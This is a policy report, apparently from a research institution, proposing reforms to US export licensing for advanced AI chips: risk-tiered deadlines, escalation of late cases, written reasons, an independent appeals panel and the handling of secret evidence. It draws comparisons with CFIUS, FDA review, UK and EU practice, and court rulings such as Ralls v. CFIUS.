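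Advance notice is a compromise between an exception and a license. An older exception, which AGORA also reproduces, required exporters to notify BIS at least 25 days before sending China certain advanced chips not designed for data centers. Requiring similar notice before a buyer's first order would give BIS time to check who owns the buyer. It would delay that order by a few weeks, and BIS could let later orders go through without the wait.

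## Setting deadlines and deciding what happens when they pass

Clear criteria don't help an exporter whose application never gets a decision. BIS already has a 90-day limit, but nothing happens when it misses it. To set a better deadline, Congress or BIS would have to decide how long a review may last, what can stop the clock, what happens when time runs out, and who is told that the deadline has passed.

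Other government programs have set deadlines and decided what happens when they pass. The interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission review large mergers under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Local governments decide whether companies can put up wireless antennas, and the FCC sets fixed time limits, known as shot clocks, for those decisions.

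| Program | Time limit | What pauses or restarts the clock | Default outcome when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | 45 days, up to 45 more for an investigation, 15 more in extraordinary circumstances, then 15 for the President | Government shutdowns, or the companies withdrawing and refiling | No automatic clearance |
| Merger review | 30 days for most deals | A demand for more information, until 30 days after the companies comply, or withdrawing and refiling | The companies can merge, but the government can still sue |
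| Wireless antennas | 60 to 150 days, depending on the structure | A prompt written notice that the application is incomplete | The applicant can sue, and some changes to existing towers get automatic approval |
| British export licenses | Targets of 20 and 60 working days | Waiting for the applicant's answers | No automatic approval |

### How long a review should take

Britain aims to finish 70 percent of standard license applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60. It missed both targets in 2025, when 53 percent of the about 15,000 applications it closed took 20 working days or less and about 1,700 took more than 60. It has met the second target only twice since introducing it in 2013, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2025 total includes some 4,100 applications that needed no license or never reached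 a decision, so Britain's record on difficult sales could be worse than these figures.

The government attributes the delays to more complex cases and a change of computer systems, since the number of applications was fairly steady. Processing times have improved a little. In the first quarter of 2026, officials closed 66 percent of applications on the new system within 20 working days and 92 percent within 60, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026).

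Britain's pair of targets is still a better measure than the single average BIS publishes. Officials can lower an average by deciding easy cases quickly, but they can't meet a 99 percent target while hundreds of hard cases are left untouched.

The Netherlands, which exports chips and the machines that make them, allows eight weeks for a licence application, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic goods*. American exporters who knew about foreign timelines told CSIS that most allies finish within 60 days, compared with 6 to 12 months or longer in the United States. Their account is secondhand, and the foreign sales may have been less sensitive, but it suggests a government can review most exports carefully in two months.

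A shorter deadline may not make decisions much faster. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines made agencies act only modestly faster and that agencies with a deadline were more likely to issue rules before taking public comments. They also point out that deadlines move staff away from work without deadlines. Their data concern rulemaking, but the same could happen in licensing. If Congress set a tight limit for AI chips alone, BIS might meet it by moving officers off machine-tool licenses.

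Deadlines may also make decisions worse. Since the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for reviewing new drugs. By 2008 it promised to decide 90 percent of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

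*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that FDA approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Carpenter afterwards admitted to mistakes in the data and published new figures, which Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports. In the new figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

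That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few misclassified drugs would change the result a lot. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center, denied that the deadlines affected safety. The difference could also arise because the comparison group probably included drugs that the FDA approved early because they raised few doubts. But the pile-up itself is hard to explain unless the deadline influenced when reviewers decided.

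CFIUS decisions also cluster around the time limit. In 2025, the median time was 45 days for cases that closed in the first stage and 91 days for those that closed in the second, where the 90-day limit can be extended if it falls on a weekend. If BIS officials behave similarly, a single 90-day limit would encourage them to take 90 days to review sales that need only 15.

### How many applications are waiting

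The number of applications in process depends on how many arrive and how long each one takes. Operations researchers call this relationship Little's law:

applications in process = arrivals per day × average days in process.

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days. If about as many arrived, the number in process at any time was

(30,500 / 365) × 62 ≈ 5,180.

At an average of 30 days, it would be

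(30,500 / 365) × 30 ≈ 2,510.

Both figures assume that BIS decides applications as fast as they arrive and that the average wait isn't changing. BIS probably fell behind in 2025, so the true number was probably above 5,180.

To cut its average processing time from 62 days to 30, BIS would have to decide about 2,670 more applications than it received, which is only 32 days of its normal output. It could use temporary staff to increase its output by 10 percent, and would then reach the 30-day average in about 320 days. After that, it could return to its old output and keep the average at 30 days, provided that applications didn't increase.

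Under a permanent shortfall, in which BIS decided 2 percent fewer applications than it received each year, the backlog would grow by 610 applications a year and the average wait by about a week a year. A shorter deadline would change neither calculation unless BIS also got more officers or spent less time on each application.

### What may stop the clock

Companies filed 207 notices with CFIUS in 2025 and withdrew 61 of them. They refiled 51 of those 61. In most of these cases, CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Refiling restarts the clock, so a case that goes through both stages twice can take 180 days without CFIUS missing a deadline, and the statistics count it as two notices.

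The companies request these withdrawals, but they aren't entirely free to refuse, because CFIUS might otherwise refer the deal to the President. CFIUS used its official 15-day extension for only eight notices. The law reserves it for extraordinary circumstances, and 15 days may be too short to negotiate conditions. Companies in merger reviews also withdraw and refile, which gives the government another 30 days and may spare the companies a document demand that would take months to answer.

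BIS could prevent this by counting the deadline from the first filing. An application that the exporter refiled, or that BIS returned without action, would keep its original date unless the exporter had changed the buyer or the goods, or increased the quantity. For this to work, officials would also need a way to extend the deadline openly. BIS could allow one 30-day extension, with a signed, written reason. This would take a few minutes to record and give a reviewer with real doubts an alternative to guessing on the last day.

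Questions to the applicant should stop the clock, since BIS can't control how quickly a company answers. But officials could then delay a decision indefinitely by continuing to ask questions. The FCC's usual rule for antennas gives a local government 30 days to list in writing what an application is missing. If it asks later, the clock keeps running. BIS could allow one combined request from all the departments by day 20, and let later questions stop the clock only if they arose from the applicant's answers or new intelligence. Reviewers would have to read each file sooner, which would be difficult during a surge in applications.

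When Britain reports how long it takes to process export license applications, it leaves out time spent waiting for documents or answers, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls*. On the newer of its two computer systems, it also restarts the count whenever an application is amended, so an exporter who waits 50 days and then amends the application goes back to zero. BIS should publish the days since the first filing alongside the days on the official clock. A large gap between the two would suggest that officials were using pauses to hide delays.

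It is reasonable to pause deadlines during a government shutdown, since most reviewers aren't at work. Shutdowns paused deadlines in CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total between October 2025 and April 2026.

A policy hold should stop the clock only if BIS publishes the hold, names the official who ordered it and gives an end date, perhaps 60 days away. Extending the hold for another 60 days would require another signature. The government sometimes needs time to think, especially after a crisis. It can usually announce a hold safely because exporters still need a license and can't rush their chips out in the meantime.

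### Approval, denial or escalation

Applicants prefer automatic approval when a deadline passes, and it works where someone can undo a mistake. If a town takes more than 60 days to decide on certain changes to an existing cell tower, the company can notify the town that its application is approved. The town can tolerate an unwanted antenna or challenge the approval in court. Similarly, the Justice Department can sue to break up a merger after the waiting period ends. But BIS can't recover chips that have reached Shanghai, and revoking the license would stop only the shipments that hadn't left.

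Automatic approval would also let an official favor a company by leaving its application alone until the deadline passed, without anyone having to sign the approval.

Automatic denial would protect security better and give the applicant a decision it could appeal, but an official could punish a company by doing nothing, and a department that expected to lose an argument could win by prolonging it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a person who has waited more than 20 working days for a response to a records request can usually go to court without first appealing inside the agency, or can keep waiting. BIS could similarly let exporters choose whether to treat a missed deadline as a denial or keep waiting, so that an official couldn't force a denial on a company just by delaying.

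The best default for most chip sales is escalation, in which a late application moves to a named senior official who must approve it, deny it or sign an extension. A person still judges the sale, and Congress knows whom to ask about the delay. Escalation would also cover late applications that no department disputes, which the present system leaves out.

Escalating a late application won't work if it goes to the person holding it up. Since Kessler reportedly reviews nearly every license, late cases should go to the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, with copies to Defense, State and Energy. If the Deputy Secretary did nothing for 10 days, any of those departments could ask the Advisory Committee on Export Policy to vote. The Secretary could still block a sale by telling the Deputy to deny it, but that would require a decision and a signature.

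The time limits also have to be ones that BIS can usually meet, so that few cases run late. If 5 percent of BIS's 30,500 applications ran late, the Deputy Secretary would receive about six every working day. At half an hour each, they would take three hours a day, and the Deputy would probably start signing whatever the staff suggested.

### Courts, Congress and late decisions

Over two decades, agencies met fewer than half of the rulemaking deadlines set by Congress but almost 80 percent of those set by courts, according to the R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015). The paper attributes the missed deadlines to unrealistic dates and the lack of any consequence for missing them. The comparison probably overstates the effect of court-set deadlines, because judges often choose a date after hearing what the agency can manage. Still, an agency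 has more reason to act on time if someone can take it back to court.

Section 706(1) of the APA lets courts compel most federal agencies to take action they have "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such suits to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take, so nobody can use them to speed up a whole program. A decision on one license application would probably qualify.

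Courts usually judge whether an agency's delay is unreasonable by the TRAC factors, named after a 1984 case that the Telecommunications Research and Action Center brought against the FCC. A judge asks whether the agency's pace follows a "rule of reason", whether Congress set a timetable, whether the delay threatens people's health and welfare, what other interests it harms, and what more urgent work an order to act faster would displace. The judge can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith.

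Applicants seldom win under this test. Judges are reluctant to help one applicant when doing so would push everyone else back. Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, describes such cases as very difficult to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline. An exporter suing BIS would have trouble even under the ordinary test, since ECRA requires only "expeditious" decisions.

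ECRA's exemption from the APA stops the exporter's suit before a judge would reach the TRAC factors. The exporter would also struggle to enforce the 90-day limit in BIS's own regulations. Courts normally enforce deadlines that agencies set for themselves, according to *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, but the usual way to enforce one is an APA suit, which the exemption blocks. An *ultra vires* claim is also unlikely to succeed because of the Changji ruling.

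Congress could set a deadline in ECRA, in days, and allow lawsuits when BIS misses it, without opening the rest of licensing to court review. The judge would order BIS to decide but would not dictate the outcome. Such a case would need much less secret evidence than an appeal against a denial, because the judge would mainly need the dates on which BIS received the application, paused the clock and acted. An official could still respond to the order with a quick denial.

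Reporting missed deadlines is easier, and BIS could start without action from Congress. If CFIUS takes more than 10 business days on average to comment on companies' draft notices, it has to explain the delay to Congress and describe what it will do about it. In 2025 it took 5.35 days on average. The reporting duty may not be the reason, but it takes almost no effort to meet. CSIS recommends that an oversight body track whether BIS meets its time limits, through a live dashboard or a quarterly report. Neither would require access to the sensitive contents of applications.

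On the day an application misses a deadline, BIS's computer system could send the applicant and an inspector a notice showing which stage the application has reached and who is responsible for it. Congress and the public could get quarterly figures for each stage, including how many applications are past their deadline and how long the oldest has waited. BIS would have to combine the figures for some destinations to avoid identifying applicants.

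### A timetable based on risk

BIS could sort license applications for advanced AI chips into three tiers. The time limits below are in calendar days from the first filing, excluding permitted pauses.

| Tier | Sales it covers | Limit | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Buyers outside arms-embargoed countries that BIS approved in the past year, for the same chips and use and no larger a total quantity | 15 days | Approval, unless an official has signed an objection |
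| Standard | New buyers, or larger orders, outside arms-embargoed countries | 45 days | Escalation |
| High risk | Buyers located or headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, very large data centers, and sales with signs of diversion | 90 days, with one 30-day extension | Escalation, after which the exporter can treat further silence as a denial and appeal |

Automatic approval in the repeat tier risks sending chips to a buyer whose ownership or customers have changed since the last review. The exporter should therefore have to certify that nothing has changed, and BIS should run an automated check against its blacklists before day 15. Any official who saw a problem could move the sale to a higher tier by signing a short explanation.

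The first two stages of the current timetable can take 39 days, so a 45-day limit leaves six days to finish a standard case if everyone agrees. If they disagree, the case should move to the 90-day timetable and keep its original filing date.

These limits are realistic only with enough staff. Suppose that BIS receives 1,000 chip applications a year: 500 repeat orders that take its officers 4 hours each, 350 standard cases that take 20, and 150 high-risk cases that take 60. The work comes to

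(500 × 4) + (350 × 20) + (150 × 60) = 18,000 hours.

If an officer can spend 1,500 hours a year on applications, 12 officers could just do the work, and 14 would leave some room for surges and departures. Each of the 14 would handle about 71 applications a year, less than half the 174 per licensing position that GAO found across BIS in 2023. Even if every case took its full limit, without pauses or extensions, only about 100 would be open at a time:

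[(500 × 15) + (350 × 45) + (150 × 90)] / 365 ≈ 101.

The volumes and hours are illustrative, and BIS would need to replace them with figures from its own records before setting the limits. Defense, State and Energy would also need staff to do their share of the work.

With 10 officers instead of 14, BIS would have 15,000 hours for 18,000 hours of work. It would either fall further behind every year or cut the average review from 18 hours to 15. With shorter reviews, it could meet every deadline while checking buyers less carefully, and the quarterly figures wouldn't show it. The FDA paid for many of its extra reviewers with fees from drug companies, but ECRA bans fees for license applications, so Congress would have to fund the additional officers.

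## Giving reasons, keeping a record and hearing appeals

BIS can meet any deadline by refusing an application with almost no explanation. The exporter then can't tell whether to find another buyer, correct a mistake or give up, and an inspector can't tell whether the official was protecting national security or one of the exporter's competitors.

The APA requires most federal agencies to explain their refusals. ECRA exempts licensing from those rules, but BIS could adopt them in its own regulations. Decades of court rulings show how much explanation is enough.

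### What the APA requires without a hearing

Most license decisions are informal adjudications, in which an official decides an individual case without a trial-type hearing. Such adjudications range from a forest ranger assigning a campsite to a regulator overseeing a bank, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023). The conference is a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure.

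Section 555(e) of the APA requires an agency that denies a written application to notify the applicant promptly and include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency can omit the statement if the reason is obvious or if it is upholding an earlier denial. The section doesn't require reasons for approvals.

In 1980 the D.C. Circuit applied this section to a military board that had refused, without explanation, to upgrade a serviceman's discharge. The court argued that writing down a reason helps free officials from "unconscious preference and irrelevant prejudice". This is plausible, since an officer who can't give a reason for refusing a license may notice the problem before anyone appeals.

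Before taking away a license, an agency must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify doing so, and give the holder a chance to comply, under section 558(c). The agency can skip these steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The D.C. Circuit held in 2022 that the FCC didn't have to give China Telecom a chance to comply before revoking its authorizations, because the company couldn't have fixed the problem.

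BIS can currently revoke an export license without notice, and it needs to be able to stop shipments the same day. It could keep that power and still send the license holder the facts behind the revocation within five days, without delaying the halt to shipments.

Ending ECRA's exemption wouldn't require formal hearings for license applications. The APA's formal-hearing rules apply only where another statute calls for a hearing on the record, and they exclude "military or foreign affairs functions", according to the U.S. Code.

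### An explanation but no trial

The Supreme Court worked out what informal adjudication requires in cases about a road, a bank and a pension plan.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. Congress had barred federal money for roads through parks if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved the route without explaining why there was no such alternative. When residents sued, the government offered affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit. The Court held that Volpe didn't have to make formal findings, but that judges had to review his decision using the information he had at the time. It sent the case back so that a judge could examine the full record and, if necessary, question the officials. Volpe later declined to approve the route, and the highway was never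 built through the park.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) dealt with a much shorter explanation. In 1967, a group applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, refused in a brief letter that called the factors in favor of a new bank "not favorable". After a second field examination he refused again, writing that he couldn't find a need for the bank and listing five local institutions that together held $40.1 million in deposits.

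An appeals court found these letters too vague and ordered a trial in which the applicants could present new evidence. The Supreme Court reversed that order. It called the explanation "curt" but said it identified the reason for the refusal, so judges could check that reason against the existing file. If judges needed more explanation, they could get it from the Comptroller. If the file didn't support the reason, they should cancel the refusal and send the application back to him.

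In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a demand for more procedure. The corporation, a government agency that insures private pensions, had taken over pension plans from LTV, a bankrupt steelmaker. It ordered LTV to take them back after the company set up new plans that made up for the benefits its workers had lost. LTV estimated that the order could raise the agency's claim against it from about $2 billion to more than $3 billion if the agency later had to take over the plans again.

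The appeals court said the agency should have shown LTV its evidence and let the company answer. The Supreme Court disagreed because neither the APA nor the pension statute gave LTV those rights, and LTV hadn't made a constitutional claim. Judges can require an agency to explain a decision well enough for them to review it, but they can't impose other procedures just because they seem fair.

Under these rulings, BIS would have to give a genuine reason for its decision, though one clear sentence could be enough, and keep the information behind it. It wouldn't have to hold a hearing. Unless Congress or BIS created a right to see the evidence, an exporter couldn't count on seeing it, even in a $1 billion dispute.

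BIS already goes beyond the APA by letting an exporter reply before a refusal becomes final, but the exporter may have to do so without knowing the facts BIS relied on.

### Which safeguards are worth their cost

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out a way to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. The government had reviewed George Eldridge's medical reports and stopped his disability payments before giving him a hearing. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, how likely a hearing was to prevent a mistake, and what hearings would cost the government. It ruled that the government could hold the hearing after stopping the payments, partly because such cases can usually be decided from written medical reports.

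A simplified version of this test can help choose safeguards for licensing, even where the Constitution doesn't require them. A safeguard is worth adopting if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that it corrects a mistake, *L* is the harm the mistake would cause, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard, including delay.

Suppose that a mistaken refusal costs $500,000. If letting the exporter reply corrects a mistake in one refusal out of 50, the reply is worth an average of $10,000 per refusal. If officials spend ten hours on the reply at $100 an hour, it costs $1,000. A hearing with witnesses might cost $30,000 and correct one more mistake in every 100 refusals, so it would be worth only $5,000. But if a mistake costs $50 million, the same hearing is worth $500,000. An appeal body should therefore be able to question witnesses in very large cases.

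The calculation leaves out the possibility that more procedure will lead to mistaken approvals. A company with good lawyers might persuade BIS to allow a sale it had rightly refused, and nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a foreign military getting the chips. This is a reason to favor safeguards that help officials get the facts right over those that mostly reward skilled argument.

The federal judge Henry Friendly listed the possible elements of a fair hearing in *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), roughly in order of importance. The costs below are rough estimates for one chip license.

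| Friendly's element | How it could work for chip licenses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased decision-maker | Officials with a financial interest step aside, and someone new hears any appeal | Minutes, plus a small appeals staff |
| Notice of the proposed action and its grounds | BIS sends a notice, as it does now | Up to an hour |
| A chance to argue against it | The exporter replies in writing, and BIS answers | 20 days for the reply and several hours for BIS |
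| Witnesses | Only if the appeal body asks for one | A day or two |
| Knowing the evidence | The exporter gets the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest | Several hours to prepare |
| A decision based only on the evidence presented | BIS can use secret evidence, but must put it in the file | Minutes |
| A lawyer | Allowed but unnecessary | Nothing for BIS |
| A record | BIS saves evidence, recommendations and contacts as they arrive | Minutes at each stage |
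| A statement of reasons | Required for refusals and approvals | Ten minutes to an hour |
| Public attendance | No, because it could expose customers and intelligence | None |
| Review by a court | Available after an internal appeal | Months, while the chips stay in the seller's hands |

In 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that all agencies adopt similar basic procedures for decisions made without hearings. It also called for review by a higher-level official or another reviewer, unless the caseload, staffing, time limits or low stakes make this impracticable. In April 2026, the conference asked for public comments on first decisions about licenses and other applications, according to the Federal Register.

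### A one-page license decision

A standard form would let BIS give reasons quickly and make it hard for officials to leave out the awkward parts. The example below returns to Alder, the hypothetical company that wants to sell 180,000 A2 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. The appeal body and an inspector could read every entry on the form.

| Entry | What BIS might write | Can Alder see it? |
|---|---|---|
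| Decision | BIS refuses a license for 180,000 A2 chips | Yes |
| Criterion applied | The buyer must prevent military users from gaining remote access, under the January 2026 rule | Yes |
| Facts relied on | The buyer checks customers' names but not their owners. One customer is a university with defense contracts | Yes |
| Answer to Alder's reply | Excluding the university wouldn't show who owns the other customers | Yes |
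| Unclassified summary | Other information indicates that one of the buyer's customers works for the Chinese military | Yes |
| What could change the decision | Ownership checks on every customer, with an outside audit | Yes |
| Agency positions | BIS staff favored approval with conditions. Defense and State favored refusal. Energy took no position | No |
| Changes to recommendations | BIS staff favored approval until day 52. The name of the official who changed this, and the reason | No |
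| Outside contacts | Alder's chief executive called the Under Secretary on day 41. A competitor's lobbyist met him on day 46 | Only Alder's own contacts, and any factual claim that BIS relied on |

Alder shouldn't see the agency positions while the case is open, because it could then lobby whichever department was opposed to the license. But if the competitor's lobbyist had claimed that Alder's buyer was supplying the army, and BIS relied on that claim, Alder would need a chance to answer it.

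The entry on possible changes is a good test of whether the reasons are adequate. The Comptroller's first letter in *Camp* didn't tell the applicants what might have changed his mind. If BIS thinks no change could make a sale acceptable, it should say so in writing, so the company can stop spending money on new applications.

The computer system should lock the page when an official signs it and add any later correction as a separate, dated entry. Officials handling tariff exclusions edited files to support the final recommendation and changed published reasons afterwards. A locked page would make both easy to detect and would show a reviewing court which reasons BIS had at the time.

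If BIS refused 90 of 1,000 chip applications a year, and spent an hour on the form for each refusal and ten minutes for each approval, the work would come to

(90 × 1) + (910 × 1/6) ≈ 242 hours.

This is about a sixth of one officer's year if the underlying file is in order. Reviewers in other departments can't always open BIS's background reports. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) includes guidance on how private parties and agency decision-makers can obtain government records for a case. For chip licenses, the simplest improvement would be to keep one classified file containing everything that any department used.

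### Who should hear appeals

The cheapest option is to give each appeal to an official who had no part in the refusal. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this for taxpayers who object when it tries to seize their assets. They can go to a separate appeals office with about 1,500 employees, which handles roughly 30,000 of these cases a year along with other tax disputes. The appeals officer must have had no previous involvement, and other IRS staff can't lobby the officer privately in ways that might compromise the officer's independence.

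On appeal, a different official could easily catch a misread specification or a mix-up between two companies. At BIS, though, every official works for the Under Secretary, who may have made the original decision. Moving the appeals officer to another part of the Commerce Department would help, but the Secretary could still pressure the officer.

An independent appeals panel would resist pressure better. It could have three members with security clearances, including at least one who understands chips. They should serve fixed terms and have no financial ties to chipmakers, cloud companies or their competitors. Because they would already be cleared, they could read the whole file in each case without delay, and they would soon learn what a normal refusal looks like.

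The panel's decisions probably couldn't be final within the executive branch. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed superior must be able to review the final decisions of patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary should therefore be able to overrule the panel, but only in writing, within five days, with copies to the inspector and the congressional committees that oversee BIS. A Secretary with a good security reason could easily meet these requirements, and they would ensure a signed record of any decision made as a favor.

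Congress could instead send appeals to a specialized court, such as the Court of International Trade, which already handles customs and tariff disputes. Its judges have life tenure, so no Secretary can replace them. But a court would take longer than a panel, and a few dozen chip cases a year might not give each judge much experience with the technology.

Ordinary courts are useful mainly as a last resort. The Federal Aviation Administration receives 400 to 500 requests a year for exemptions from its aircraft safety rules, not counting drones, and refused applicants almost never go to court. The Administrative Conference of the United States says such suits are generally rare because they are expensive and slow, and because companies don't want to damage their relationship with an agency.

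The panel would be the best place for most appeals. An exporter that lost there could then petition the D.C. Circuit, which would check whether the file reasonably supported the decision. The judges would have the panel's reasoning as well as BIS's.

### What Ralls obtained from CFIUS

Courts have already required the government to share unclassified evidence in a national security case. In March 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy installation. CFIUS restricted construction and then sent the case to President Obama. In September, he ordered Ralls to sell the companies within 90 days, although nobody had shown Ralls the evidence.

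In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (Henderson, 2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated Ralls's constitutional right to due process. The government had to notify the company of the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014). Henderson added that the President didn't have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions, and that CFIUS could meet the requirement by following this procedure before the case reached him.

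A district judge then ordered CFIUS to hand over the unclassified material and list anything it was withholding under executive privilege. According to Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, Ralls could reply in writing, and CFIUS would make a new recommendation. The President's order stayed in force in the meantime. Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* (2014) reports that CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages on November 21, 2014.

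It isn't clear how useful those pages were. Nova Daly, a former head of CFIUS at the Treasury Department, told Inside Defense that there was little unclassified information to share apart from internal deliberations. Wiley also doubted that access would be enough for Ralls to address the government's concerns.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the new procedure had led to a better decision. Martin (2015), in *CFIUS*, reports that by November 2015 CFIUS had agreed to let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* notes that the settlement also left open whether CFIUS can issue orders without the President. Ralls had spent more than three years on the dispute, which would be far too long a delay for a chip sale.

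Most license applicants couldn't rely on this ruling even if they had the time. Ralls already owned the wind farm companies when the President ordered it to give them up, but a company applying for a discretionary license usually has no property right in it, so due process doesn't apply. A company whose license BIS revoked might have a better claim, although it accepted the license knowing BIS could revoke it.

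BIS should therefore write the *Ralls* procedure into its regulations and follow it before a refusal becomes final. Most chip files would be far shorter than 3,487 pages, and BIS already allows 20 days for a reply. The added work would be separating classified from unclassified material, and officials could reduce it by marking each document when it enters the file.

### Secret evidence and special advocates

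Sharing unclassified evidence doesn't help when the decisive fact is classified. If a classified report wrongly identified one of the Shanghai buyer's customers as a military supplier, Alder could read every unclassified page without discovering the mistake.

Such mistakes happen. In 2004 an FBI agent misunderstood a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. She sued in 2006, and the government fought for years to keep the evidence secret. It argued that the judge couldn't order security clearances for her lawyers, and that it should win because the evidence was secret. The agent's error was revealed only around the trial in December 2013. A cleared reviewer with access to the form and the agent could have found it within hours.

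In American criminal cases, a judge can limit classified evidence to defense lawyers with security clearances and let prosecutors substitute unclassified summaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants*. If the government refuses to disclose something the defense needs, the judge can dismiss the charges. An exporter has no comparable leverage, because the sale stays blocked while the government withholds the evidence.

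Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in some cases that involve secret evidence. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security and extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases in 2013. The advocate sees the secret evidence, argues that the government should disclose more of it, and challenges the rest in the absence of the person affected. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without the court's permission.

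In 2011, most special advocates told the British government that closed hearings were inherently unfair, because an advocate can't effectively challenge an allegation without asking the accused person about it. Alder might know at once that the supposed military supplier was a hospital with a similar name, but its advocate couldn't ask. Officials may also keep more evidence secret once a procedure makes it easy.

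Britain's highest court addressed part of the problem in 2009 by requiring the government to give people under strict anti-terrorism orders enough information to instruct their advocates. It has also found that secret evidence can matter less than officials suggest. In 2013, the court held a closed hearing about the Treasury's sanctions on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, then ruled for the bank and said the secret material had made no difference.

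Special advocates are more defensible for chip licenses than for cases about someone's freedom, because a company usually stands to lose only money. The panel should appoint one when secret evidence was decisive, and let the advocate send the exporter written questions that a security officer has checked. The advocates should come from a standing list of lawyers who already have clearances, because if BIS had to clear the exporter's own lawyer for each case, an official could stall an appeal by delaying the clearance.

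American appeals courts differ on summaries of secret evidence. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled in favor of more disclosure to a charity that the Treasury had sanctioned. It held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The D.C. Circuit has generally required access only to the unclassified evidence, as in *Ralls*. If Congress sent all license cases to the D.C. Circuit, it should put the right to a summary in the statute.

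### Appeals under EU dual-use law

Exporters in the European Union can challenge a license refusal in court. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 leaves most licensing decisions to national authorities, which must consider factors such as foreign policy, the end use and the risk of diversion. It doesn't create an EU appeal body, so exporters rely on national procedures and on Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees a court remedy when a government violates someone's rights under EU law.

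A German exporter can generally file an objection with the licensing agency within a month and then sue in an administrative court. A Dutch exporter usually has six weeks to object before going to court. Judges leave the authorities considerable room for foreign policy judgments, so an exporter with the right to sue may still be unlikely to win.

Article 47 also limits the use of secret evidence. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that Britain had to tell a man with French and Algerian citizenship at least the essence of the security grounds on which it had refused to admit him. The court would probably expect something similar for a refused export license, though the details might differ because less is at stake.

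A mistaken refusal in one country can affect decisions in others. National authorities tell each other about refusals, and an authority that wants to approve an essentially identical sale must first consult the one that issued the refusal. This discourages exporters from shopping for the most lenient government, but it also makes it more important to have a way to correct errors.

Court review hasn't prevented the Netherlands from controlling exports of some of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. This suggests that the United States could allow court review too, but the evidence is modest because Dutch officials handle far fewer applications and a different mix of goods.

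### What happens when an exporter wins

When an exporter wins, the panel or court should return the application to BIS for a new decision rather than order it to issue the license. Judges did this for the Hartsville bank, and it makes even more sense for chips. BIS may have had a good reason to refuse the license but explained it badly, and it couldn't recover the chips once they were exported.

The weakness of this remedy is that the agency can reach the same result with better reasons, as the Administrative Conference of the United States says agencies often do. The Pentagon relisted both DJI and Hesai. A few rules would make a second refusal more meaningful:

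- An official who didn't handle the first decision should make the new one, within 25 days.
- The application should keep its original filing date.
- If BIS refuses again for a different reason, it should explain why it didn't give that reason earlier.
- If the panel finds that an improper contact influenced the case, it should refer the matter to the inspector.

The same approach can apply to revoked licenses. Shipments should remain stopped during the appeal, but the panel should hear the case within 14 days because the holder may already have customers waiting. The same deadline should apply to "is informed" letters. BIS could still halt a sale immediately, and the company would get an independent answer in two weeks.

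### A calendar for appeals

The timetable below counts calendar days from the notice that BIS intends to refuse.

| Day | Who must act | What they must do | If they miss the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BIS | Send the proposed decision, unclassified evidence and a summary of any secret evidence | The clock doesn't start |
| 20 | Exporter | Reply | BIS can decide without a reply |
| 30 | BIS | Issue a final decision that answers the reply | The exporter can go straight to the panel |
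| 45 | Exporter | Appeal | The refusal stands |
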